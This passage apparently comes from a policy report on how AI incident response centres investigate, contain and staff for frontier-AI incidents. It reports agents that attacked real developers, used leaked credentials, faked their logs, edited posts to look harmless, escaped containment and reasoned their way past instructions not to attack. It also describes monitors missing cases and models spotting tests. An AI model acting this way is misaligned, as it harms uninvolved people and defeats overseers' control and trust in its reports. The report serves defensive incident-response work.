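After a centre receives a report and calls the developer, its staff have to find out which model acted, what instructions it had, what it did and whether it could do the same again. They need the developer's cooperation for most of this, and some of the evidence is commercially valuable or dangerous to copy.

### Six levels of access

| Level | Questions it answers | What it exposes |
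|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use of the model | Can any customer make the model do this? | Nothing that customers cannot already see |
| Use with safeguards removed | What will the model attempt if no filter stops it? | Dangerous abilities, to whoever controls the account |
| Transcripts and tool logs | What did the agent do, in what order and on whose instructions? | Users' data, victims' passwords and unrepaired security holes |
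| The surrounding software | How did the agent get out, and why did no alarm stop it? | Trade secrets and a map of the developer's defences |
| Weights and internal activity | Do the model's stated reasons match what was going on inside it? | The weights themselves, if anyone can copy them |
| The engineers | What was supposed to happen, and did anyone notice something earlier? | Potentially any company secret, and the time of people handling the emergency |

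Responders with an ordinary account can confirm a new jailbreak in minutes, but only in a released model. To see how a model behaves without its filters, they need access to a version with the safeguards removed. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth, so a responder who tried the same attacks on the public product might have learned only that the filters worked. Responders also need a model with relaxed safeguards to help them analyse attacks, because commercial models refused to process Hugging Face's attack records.

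Transcripts are the most useful evidence during an emergency because they record the prompt, the model's reasoning, and each command and its result. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store of Python software. The transcript showed that 15 outside systems had installed the package, that the agent had used one company's leaked credentials to get into its database, and that it was preparing another package when the session ran out of time. A responder who read the transcript that day would have known whom to warn. Responders should ask for the model's full reasoning, because developers often supply a shortened version. The Record mentions that Anthropic has a smaller model summarise Mythos 5's reasoning, and a summary can omit important details.

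Responders need the network settings, permissions and monitoring software around the model to find out why the agent could reach the internet, because a transcript does not show this. The developer may not have all of these. An outside partner built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents, so a centre would have needed that company's records too.

Investigators can trace a break-in without the model's weights. Researchers use the weights to study a model's internal activity, but the results are still hard to interpret. When Anthropic studied Mythos 5 this way, it found weak evidence that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. A developer can do this analysis itself and hand over the results, so the weights need not leave its machines.

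Engineers know things that logs don't record. An investigator who interviewed OpenAI's staff after the July outage might have connected it with the sighting in May. An emergency agreement should therefore prioritise access to transcripts and engineers, even though testing usually begins with access to the model.

### What to preserve in the first hours

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) is an early-stage proposal for dividing up the work. In the first six hours, the developer would secure the logs, note the model version, restrict access to the evidence and record what happened separately from any explanation of it. The developer can get to the evidence fastest but also has commercial reasons to settle on a convenient explanation. Anthropic's experience supports keeping the record separate from the explanation. In July it described its incidents as closer to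 operational failures, in which the models mistook real targets for part of the exercise and attacked them. In September it withdrew that explanation because it had relied too much on the models' statements about themselves.

The 2026 incidents suggest what the developer or operator should save:

- The exact model version and its settings, including which filters were on. Mythos 5 and its successor Mythos 5.1 behaved very differently in later tests, so a test of the wrong version could mislead everyone.
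- The prompts, word for word. Anthropic's partner told the models that they had no internet access, which was false.
- The tools, accounts and network connections that the agent could use at each point.
- Every summary the agent worked from. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the earlier transcript with a summary, a step called compaction. In the UK incident, the summary described real people with words such as "persona", and an investigator who had only the full log would not know what the model was working from.
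- Copies of whatever the agent left on other people's systems. PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour, which protected users but could also have destroyed evidence.

The logs must also be out of the agent's reach, since agents in the Hugging Face incident faked parts of theirs. In the UK incident, an agent edited its earlier public posts to look harmless after someone challenged them, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. A developer can protect the logs by copying each entry, as the agent works, to a separate machine that accepts additions but no changes. On the first day, it can also send the centre a hash of the files, a short digital fingerprint that will no longer match if anyone alters them.

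A fingerprint cannot show that an entry was false when the machine recorded it. To detect this, responders need a second record that does not depend on the agent, such as network traffic. AISI's security team discovered its incident because data was leaving a test machine through the anonymity network Tor. The team stopped all runs within an hour of the alert.

Developers should also suspend the routine deletion of old logs, because the first search may miss something. For the same reason, a centre should treat a developer's first report that it found nothing else as provisional. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth, from January, in a set of tests with internet access that it had overlooked. It then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.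 AISI went back through about 40,000 of its own transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Why a rerun may show nothing

A model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can lead to an attack in one run and ordinary work in the next. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 test runs. If each rerun had the same 9 in 43 chance, the chance of seeing such an action at least once in *n* reruns would be 1 − (34/43)ⁿ. A single rerun would show no unsanctioned action 79% of the time. Responders would need 13 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing any unsanctioned action, and far more to see the most serious one.

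Even that calculation is too optimistic, because the original runs affected one another. One agent left messages and reusable accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub, which later agents found and used, and a fresh rerun would not have them.

Investigators also cannot let a model attack a real person again, so they have to simulate the internet. They usually do this with a second model that makes up the result of each command, and the model under test may notice the simulation. In AISI's simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated. Because the original runs can last more than a day, investigators usually restart them partway through, when the model has begun its attack and may just continue it.

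Rerunning a model from the same transcript can produce better or worse behaviour than the original run. During one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was real, but in most reruns it continued. Failure to reproduce an event is therefore weak evidence that the event didn't happen. Reruns are more useful for testing causes, which investigators can do by changing one piece of information and comparing many runs.

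### AISI's replays of its own incident

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used this method to study why the model had attacked a real software project during AISI's tests. They reconstructed the summary Mythos 5 would have been working from just before it submitted malicious code, and replaced the misleading words with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. From each version, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer. They ran each model 225 times, with 25 runs at each of nine levels of clarification.

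After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But even with all 16 clarifications, it attacked or prepared to attack in every run. When the researchers added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

The researchers also examined the model's arguments that the maintainer was not real. Mythos 5 often cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. It even cited the year 2026 on the system clock as a sign of a simulation. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported continuing the attack. They called this "motivated reasoning" and suspected that training had rewarded completing tasks too strongly, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this.

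In a second experiment, eight models worked on 100 simulated hacking tasks. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Anthropic's newer models did much better, but were also more likely to suspect that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the improvement.

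The replays are strong evidence that Mythos 5's behaviour was not a simple misunderstanding, because correcting the misunderstanding did not stop it. They are weaker evidence about how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use. The researchers used Anthropic's Opus 5 to run the simulations and classify the results, so they could have missed errors that Claude models share.

### Anthropic's assessments of its incidents

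For its September assessment, Anthropic read the models' reasoning, inserted questions partway through the transcripts, reran edited versions of them and examined the models' internal activity. It had access to everything, including the training records.

The clearest result on Mythos 5 was that the model could recognise a real system but rarely did so in the middle of its task. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model each result from the incident separately, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real after only 1% of its actions.

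Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention that it might be, but the model took harmful actions about as often as before. An unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. A reminder of the task's limits made the model stop immediately in 90% of runs when the reminder came last, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after the reminder. These results fit AISI's findings reasonably well. Responders should not rely on a message to the agent when they can cut off its access.

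Anthropic also tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. The live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. A centre that asks a developer only for its monitor's alerts could miss such a case too, so it should also ask for the commands and network records.

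Anthropic had reasons to be lenient with itself, but it published the Mythos 5 transcript and replaced its July explanation with a more damaging one. It did not find a single root cause in its training. It also studied the fourth incident in less depth, which an outsider might not have chosen to do. METR is to investigate all four incidents under an extendable eight-week agreement. Its investigators can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with them.

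### METR's reviews of developers' risk reports

An outside reviewer can also check a developer's account of its own risks against material that the public never sees. Anthropic gave METR (2026) an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR reviewed that report and then a revised version that Anthropic had not yet published, and promised a further review if the public text changed in ways that affected METR's opinions. It made the same promise when it reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

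A response centre would need a similar rule because developers also revise their accounts of incidents, as Anthropic did between July and September. The centre should record which version it checked and check the new one if the developer changes anything important.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. This tells the public whether the withheld material matters without revealing it. A response centre could publish the same kind of statement after an incident, provided it had seen the unredacted records itself. Otherwise readers would have only the developer's summary, which can leave them too confident even if every sentence is accurate.

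### What existing agreements cover

Safety institutes already have more access than most outsiders. AISI has voluntary partnerships with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, and by November 2024 it was testing models before their release. As a "trusted testing partner", it can have the cyber filters switched off, as it did for GPT-6 Astra before release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) gives the results. Its staff have also attacked developers' internal monitors to find weaknesses, which gives them some experience of the software around a model.

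In the United States, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes joint work in which CAISI and its British counterpart looked for security flaws and the companies made improvements. This planned testing is useful preparation because the staff on both sides know each other, but it does not settle what a developer must provide at short notice in an emergency, including outside working hours.

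Voluntary access can also stop when it is most useful. In September, weeks after the UK incident, Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. By late October AISI had published tests of that model with access to its full reasoning, so cooperation had not broken down, but a centre handling an emergency could not have waited a month.

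A bigger gap is that pre-release testing does not cover models that a developer never intends to release, such as the research models in the Hugging Face breach and in one of Anthropic's four incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August risk report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that the company does not plan to release. METR's agreement with Anthropic shows that outsiders can examine an incident involving an internal model if the developer consents.

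Even willing organisations have needed weeks to agree terms of access. AISI announced on 4 August that it intended to have METR review its incident, but was still working out the scope. It was sharing the transcripts with METR in late October. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents on 30 July, was still planning its work with METR on 31 August, and had signed the agreement by 9 September. These delays were tolerable because the attacks were over. If an agent is still running, responders need the first transcript within an hour or two, which is possible only if both sides have signed the terms beforehand. The terms should cover internal models and the records of outside testing partners, and name the people who may see unredacted material.

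### Security objections and secure rooms

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Every outside organisation that runs a model without safeguards is another place where something can go wrong. In 2026 there were incidents both at AISI and in tests that Anthropic's partner had built. Anthropic then paused outside cyber testing of its unreleased models, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the conditions on which testing resumed. By default, testers must keep the model in a sealed environment without internet access and check before each test that the seal works. They must also tell the model what is out of bounds and monitor it as it runs.

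A centre that wants to rerun an agent should meet the same conditions. The objection is stronger for weights, because a copy on a government server would give thieves a second target. Anthropic has been reducing the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. Responders seldom need the weights, so a centre should not ask for a copy in an emergency.

The security case against sharing transcripts is much weaker. Reading a log cannot release an agent, though the log may contain passwords or describe an unpatched vulnerability. AISI and Anthropic dealt with this in their joint work by letting a few researchers at each organisation read unredacted transcripts, while a larger group used redacted ones. A centre could do the same from the first day, with a few named staff reading the originals.

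Responders can read the most sensitive evidence at the developer's offices or in a secure room, using machines with no outside connection and taking away only notes that both sides have checked. This protects weights and trade secrets well, but travel takes hours, few people can work there at once, and comparing the developer's logs with the victim's is difficult. The developer also decides which files to put on the machines, so responders should be able to ask for any record from the relevant period and note any refusal in their findings.

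Access is best divided by urgency. On the first day, responders read transcripts remotely and talk to the engineers by phone. Over the following days, a small team visits to inspect network settings and monitors and to watch the developer's staff run any tests that involve the weights. If a developer refuses, a centre that depends on voluntary agreements can only publish the refusal or turn to a body that can compel access, such as the European Commission under the EU AI Act.

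## Containing an incident that has no patch

Once responders know what a model did, they have to keep it from doing the same thing again. A model's developer often has no equivalent of a software patch, so responders have to rely on containment, which means taking steps to stop an incident from spreading or continuing, whether or not anyone understands its cause.

### Why a model is harder to correct than software

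A software flaw sits in particular lines of code. A programmer can change those lines and rerun the attack to confirm that it fails, and the same attack will keep failing. OpenAI did this with the flaws its agents had used in Artifactory, its internal software-package service. It reported them to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, and the two companies reproduced the flaws and tested the patches together. Patching has limits, since the agents soon got back onto the internet through a different flaw.

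If a model attacks strangers, the behaviour comes from billions of weights that training adjusted together, not from a line of code, and developers cannot reliably find and remove the weights responsible. They can train the model further or put filters around it. But O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) point out in *Deployment corrections* that a standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, only steers a model away from dangerous outputs, which leaves the capability in place.

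If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 3,000 clean tests, the model might still fail once in every 1,000 tasks, which is 1,000 failures a day if it handles a million tasks a day. This estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which is doubtful for models that can recognise a test.

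A developer can greatly reduce a problem without fixing it. When OpenAI ran a security test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get, it found that its models' tendency to attack the test machinery fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. That improvement disappears when somebody runs the model without the extra software, as OpenAI had done in July.

The closest substitute for a patch is to return to a version of the model from before the problem arose. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was learning to game its rewards. Staff discarded three days of training, restarted from an earlier saved version and changed the training tasks. They lost little work because they had caught the problem within days. A developer that discovers unwanted behaviour months after release may have to discard far more.

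### The deployment corrections framework

O'Brien and colleagues wrote their framework for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy when there was very little public work on what to do about a dangerous model already in use. They borrowed the stages of computer incident response and added a range of "deployment corrections", from mild to severe:

- block certain users, or admit only approved ones;
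- limit how often people can use the model;
- filter its outputs or remove functions, such as customers' ability to train it further;
- forbid high-stakes uses, or cut the model off from outside tools;
- shut it down.

The framework separates containment from remediation, which means fixing the underlying problem. If someone is using a model to design a pathogen, the developer can contain the incident by closing the account. That fails if the design is already circulating, although restricting the model to approved users can still stop other people from producing their own designs. Remediation takes much longer because the developer has to change the model and test the change. A response centre can therefore press for containment within the hour without waiting for an explanation of what went wrong.

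All of this assumes the developer controls access to the model. The paper acknowledges that its restrictions are largely unenforceable once weights are public. It was also written with released models in mind, whereas most of the 2026 incidents happened during training or testing.

### A dangerous capability in a hosted model

Suppose a researcher shows that certain prompts make a public model give a novice useful help with a biological weapon. Within hours, the developer can close the accounts that used those prompts and filter out the dangerous answers. If people get round the filter, the developer can switch off the function involved or admit only approved customers. It can also roll back to an earlier version, but must first check that version for the same capability. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a developer may have to pull several versions. Withdrawing the model altogether comes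 last because it hurts every user.

The disruption from withdrawing a model depends on who relies on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products were built on either. Withdrawing a model that runs inside a hospital's software could endanger people. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree on fallbacks with such customers in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Contracts should also allow for emergency restrictions, so that a promise of constant service does not push a developer to restore the model too soon.

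These plans depend on the developer's list of critical users, which may be incomplete. A hospital, for example, may be using the model through another company's product without the developer knowing. Keeping approved customers connected is also risky because attackers could break into their accounts. In one of the framework's invented scenarios, the company cuts off everyone for this reason.

The government-ordered withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted 18 days. If Anthropic was right that the cause was a single narrow jailbreak, adding a filter or disabling one function would probably have been a better first step. An agreed scale of restrictions would have given the government and Anthropic options to discuss between full access and complete withdrawal.

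A model is much easier to withdraw before a wide release. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* reports that Anthropic decided in the spring not to release its Mythos model to the public because of the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI gave a few of its own staff monitored access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. When the model did things that earlier tests had not revealed, the company paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and restored access.

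A developer can switch off its own model without a response centre, but it cannot easily tell whether competitors' models have the same capability. A centre could privately give those competitors the test for it. The centre could also find outside testers to help decide whether to restore access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model known to be capable of catastrophic failure.

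### When a suspension pays

Let *p* be the chance that leaving a model available leads to serious harm, *L* the loss if it does, and *r* the share of that loss which a suspension would avert. On average, suspending the model saves *prL*. If the suspension costs *C*, including the cost to users, it pays when

*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

As an illustration, suppose a suspension costs $50 million and would avert 60% of a possible $5 billion loss, or $3 billion. The threshold is then $50 million divided by $3 billion, or about 1.7%.

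Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event to within a percentage point, so even such a low threshold may not settle whether to suspend the model. Suppose one expert puts *p* at 0.2% and another at 10%. If the first is right, suspension costs $50 million and averts an expected loss of $6 million. If the second is right, it averts an expected loss of $300 million. An official who averages the two estimates should suspend the model if the second gets more than about 15% of the weight. The formula cannot set that weight, so the official has to judge how far to trust the second expert. The formula is more useful when all the plausible estimates fall on the same side of the threshold.

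The share averted, *r*, is also uncertain. If attackers can switch to another company's model, *r* might be only 0.1, which raises the threshold to 10%.

Milder measures also affect whether full suspension is worthwhile. Suppose that switching off one function would cost $5 million and avert 40% of the loss. That is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 0.25%. Full suspension would cost another $45 million and avert only another 20% of the loss, so the extra step is worthwhile only when *p* is above 4.5%. Someone who compared full suspension only with doing nothing would set the threshold at 1.7% and suspend too readily.

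Developers have the opposite bias, because they pay much of the cost of a suspension while other people would suffer most of the harm. If a developer expected to bear the whole $50 million but only a tenth of the loss, its own threshold would be about 17%. At probabilities between 1.7% and 17%, it would save money by leaving the model up, even though a suspension would be better for society as a whole. A centre should therefore make its own estimate, regardless of who has the legal power to order a suspension.

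### Stolen or published weights

Nobody can recall model weights once someone else has copied them. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI moved the weights of the research models involved to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. These steps protect the weights a developer still holds, but they don't affect a copy that a thief has already decrypted.

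After a model is stolen, the developer's most useful asset is its own copy. Tests of that copy with the safeguards off show what the thief can now do, which determines whom to warn. If the model is good at hacking, the developer should first call banks, utilities and makers of widely used software. If the model is good at biology, the first calls should go to health agencies and companies that make DNA to order.

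Those calls should not wait for evidence of harm. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, which compares the escalation rules in EU and Californian law, notes that a developer that detects the theft of its weights is unlikely to see what the thief does with them.

The next job is to harden whatever the stolen model threatens. The developer can use its own copy to look for software vulnerabilities that the thief could find with the stolen one, and report them to the software's makers. The 2023 framework suggests a similar way to defend other models, in which a company obtains a copy of a rival's leaked model and uses it to train its own attack detectors. Finding vulnerabilities first helps only if people install the patches, which was already the slow part in 1988. Biological threats are worse, because there may be no patch for those either, and screening DNA orders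 or stockpiling medicines takes much longer than updating software.

A centre can also ask sites that distribute models to take the files down, and ask cloud companies to refuse to run them. Frontier models need a lot of expensive hardware, so a criminal group would probably have to rent it. O'Brien and colleagues think the companies that supply computing power may have unique leverage over monitoring and shutdown. But a cloud company may not be able to tell what a customer is running, and a government with its own data centres would not be affected. Takedowns mainly allow time for hardening, so the centre should ask for them on the first day.

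Openly published weights are even harder to contain than stolen ones. The people who downloaded them did so legally, many have built products on them, and hosts have less reason to remove them. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch. The remaining options are to warn defenders and harden systems. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. If OpenAI is right, defenders will need the same hardening even if nobody steals any weights.

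### A misbehaving agent

OpenAI's technical report on the July breach describes in detail how a developer stopped its own agents, including what went wrong.

**Stopping the processes**

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. The staff on call traced the activity to a security test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Stopping it would have meant losing one test run. OpenAI has since reversed the default. Under the rules in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

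The rule depends on a working shutdown switch. On 20 September an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. Developers should test these switches regularly, and the person who answers an alert should check that the run has stopped.

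**Responders should revoke credentials.** In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used to exchange messages. Stopping the agents would not have been enough, because the day before, agents based on a different model had found key material left over from the earlier break-in and used it to regain administrator access. Hugging Face replaced the stolen credentials and a wider set, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*. That is sensible when nobody is sure what an agent has read.

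**Responders need to find every copy of the model.** The same model may be running in other tests, and developers may have trained other models from it. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it, but missed a version that it found four days later. A list of where each version runs, kept up to date before any emergency, would probably have revealed it sooner.

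An agent may harm people who have nothing to do with its goal. OpenAI's agents stored stolen credentials and files in somebody's account at another company, and they took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. A centre should therefore ask for every outside account and machine the agents used, as well as the intended target, so that it can tell all the victims.

**Containment includes deciding when work may resume.** OpenAI restarted its tests too soon after the outage in early July. After the Hugging Face breach, it blocked the test involved and initially cut off outside network access for the whole research environment. Each kind of work could then resume separately once it met new requirements. One requirement is that no single broken component can give an agent access to the internet. This is a good restart condition because testers can check it even if nobody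 fully understands why the model misbehaved.

### Preparing for an agent that its developer cannot stop

OpenAI could stop its agents in July because it controlled the machines that ran them. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American policy research institute, studied what governments should prepare in case a developer no longer controls those machines. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results.

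Somani and colleagues found that developers' safety policies had no consistent approach to escalation and no clear threshold for an emergency response. An example is the decision of 27 June 2026, when the staff on call had correctly identified what the agents were doing but had no rule requiring them to stop it. OpenAI began writing severity-based triggers after the breach. Somani and colleagues also warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. They recommend fast, flexible containment measures and regular exercises.

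*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides catastrophic cases into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. In the costly cases, responders should contain the system before trying to neutralise it. Automatic circuit breakers suit accidents, while cases with a hostile actor need people with the authority to escalate. If regaining control is impossible, only earlier investment in resilience will help, by limiting what the AI can attack.

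In a 2025 paper for RAND, Michael Vermeer assessed last-resort measures against a rogue AI and concluded that every option had significant limitations and risks. One option was a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that damages electronics. The pulse might not disable shielded systems, would wreck infrastructure that people need, and could start a nuclear war. A response centre would do much more good by getting developers to test their shutdown switches than by planning for such measures.

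### The pauses of 2026

Developers used pauses several times in 2026, mostly to gain time for better safeguards. The table draws on the two companies' own accounts and, for September, on TechSpot.

| When | Company | What stopped | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its training environments, for about a month | Each repaired environment had to pass a new review |
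| From July | OpenAI | Research runs in which models could execute code or use the internet | Case by case, under new controls |
| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring; the largest planned run stayed on hold |
| Summer | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Testers had to adopt new safety practices |
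| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Real-time monitoring; some still needed manual review |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Validated fixes and more adversarial testing |

Anthropic's freeze in April is the clearest case of a pause that helped staff find problems. They flagged more than 10% of the training environments in use for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could get by cheating. Anthropic suspects that the faults it missed contributed to its later incidents.

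OpenAI's summer pause had mixed results. Another model escaped in September despite the new barriers, but the company learned of it within 15 minutes. In July, more than a week had passed between the break-in at Hugging Face and the alert at OpenAI. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research from these measures and estimated that monitoring took computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. It also abandoned the model that escaped in September and planned a fresh training run.

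People disagree about how long a pause should last. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued that developers should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards instead of setting a fixed delay. That is right in principle, but somebody has to decide when the standard is met. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to resume only when "confident" that it had additional safeguards. Outsiders cannot check a company's confidence, so a centre could ask for something more specific, for example that the automatic shutdown work in ten unannounced drills in a row.

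Competition makes long pauses unlikely. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had resumed most of its paused work by the end of August and that neither company was stopping development. Both companies' leaders have called for an industry-wide slowdown, but TechSpot reports that such calls have already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. If several developers share a fault, a public body could ask them all to pause the same kind of run. This would put each developer at less of a disadvantage than pausing alone, and it would look less like a deal between competitors.

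### When a public warning helps attackers

Without a repair to wait for, a centre has to decide whom to warn first and how much to reveal.

A warning does harm when it teaches attackers something new that their targets cannot use to protect themselves. The exact wording of a jailbreak is one example, since a criminal can paste it into a chatbot but a hospital cannot use it to defend itself. The centre should send the wording to other developers privately and publish only a general description until those developers' filters block it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) similarly calls for timely notice of actionable information to "the right sets of actors". But once a jailbreak is circulating on public forums, withholding the wording mostly protects the developer's reputation.

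Whether to announce a theft of model weights is harder to decide. The thief already knows about it, but an announcement could prompt other criminals to look for a copy. The centre should therefore warn software makers privately before it tells the public. This head start will have to be short, because news shared with hundreds of organisations will leak. The centre should have a public notice ready from the beginning and publish it as soon as copies appear openly or ordinary users need to act.

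An early warning is usually more useful when the incident involves a misbehaving agent. Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July without knowing who had attacked it. The company advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for suspicious activity. Users could follow this advice the same day, and it was of little use to an attacker. OpenAI first heard of the break-in from the notice.

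Early notices will contain gaps and mistakes. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* traces how the public account changed. In its first notice, Hugging Face reported access to a limited set of internal data and left open whether customers were affected. On 27 July the company added a detailed timeline and its findings about customer content, and it later corrected the stated length of the attack. On 30 July it corrected its account of third parties' role. A centre should date each version of a warning, mark what is still unconfirmed, and be especially careful about naming anyone as responsible.

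Responders sometimes have a reason to keep quiet even when a warning would help. O'Brien and colleagues mention that letting an intruder think it is undetected can be worthwhile, because defenders can then learn who it is and how to keep it out. That may work against a patient human spy, but OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems within hours. A centre that watched them for a day would have learned a lot, but too late to limit the attack.

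## Staffing a centre around the clock

An AI agent that spreads through a company's servers in hours can do most of its damage in one night. To warn other targets in time, a response centre needs somebody awake to take the report and call the developer.

### How many people a desk needs

A year has 8,760 hours. Someone with a 40-hour week has 2,080 paid hours a year and works about 1,700 of them after leave, public holidays, sickness and training. Staffing one desk at all times therefore takes 8,760 / 1,700, or about 5.2 people. Three desks need about 16 people, not counting managers and specialists.

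Even that may be too few. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps two officers on watch at all times in an operations centre that takes incident reports from nuclear plants. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NRC's Headquarters Operations Center Staffing* (2018) counts only 1,420 productive hours a year per person. The two posts take 17,520 hours, so the centre needed at least 12.3 staff, or about 6.2 per post. At that rate, three desks would need 19 people.

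A staff of 16 to 19 would cost $4 million to $4.75 million a year if each person cost $250,000 with overheads. The reporting hub proposed in 2024 had a budget of $10–25 million, so a centre with similar funding could afford round-the-clock cover.

### The cost of office hours

A centre that opens from nine to five, Monday to Friday, is closed for 128 of the week's 168 hours. If reports arrive at random times, 76% of them arrive when nobody is there. A report that arrives during a closed period of *g* hours waits *g*/2 hours on average. The week has four closed nights of 16 hours and a closed weekend of 64, so the average wait over all reports is

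(4 × 16² + 64²) / (2 × 168) ≈ 15 hours

A report filed just after five on Friday waits the full 64 hours.

The weekend accounts for 80% of that waiting. A centre that kept the same hours seven days a week would cut the average wait to about five hours and the longest to 16. It would need 1.7 people per desk, compared with 1.2 for weekdays alone. This is a good first step for a new centre that cannot yet staff its nights, though 16 hours is too long for an attack in progress.

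The Hugging Face breach shows why weekend staffing matters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives daily counts of the roughly 17,600 actions that investigators recovered for 9 to 13 July. Two-thirds fell on the Saturday and Sunday, and the last came on Monday, after the security team had cut off network access. A week later, OpenAI's own alert also came on a Sunday.

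A centre staffed at weekends might still have heard nothing on 11 July. Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but the alerts' priority stayed too low. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Developers need the same arrangement, and each should give the centre a phone number that someone with the authority to stop a run will answer at night.

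### Three ways to cover nights and weekends

The table assumes 1,700 working hours per person.

| Type of cover | Desk staff | Response at night | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three desks, always staffed | 16 | Immediate | Specialists are idle most nights |
| Two desks always staffed, specialists on call | 11, plus the on-call list | Immediate for the first calls, slower for expert advice | Depends on specialists answering |
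| Three desks shared across three time zones | 16, at three sites | Immediate | Frequent handovers, and each site needs access to the records |

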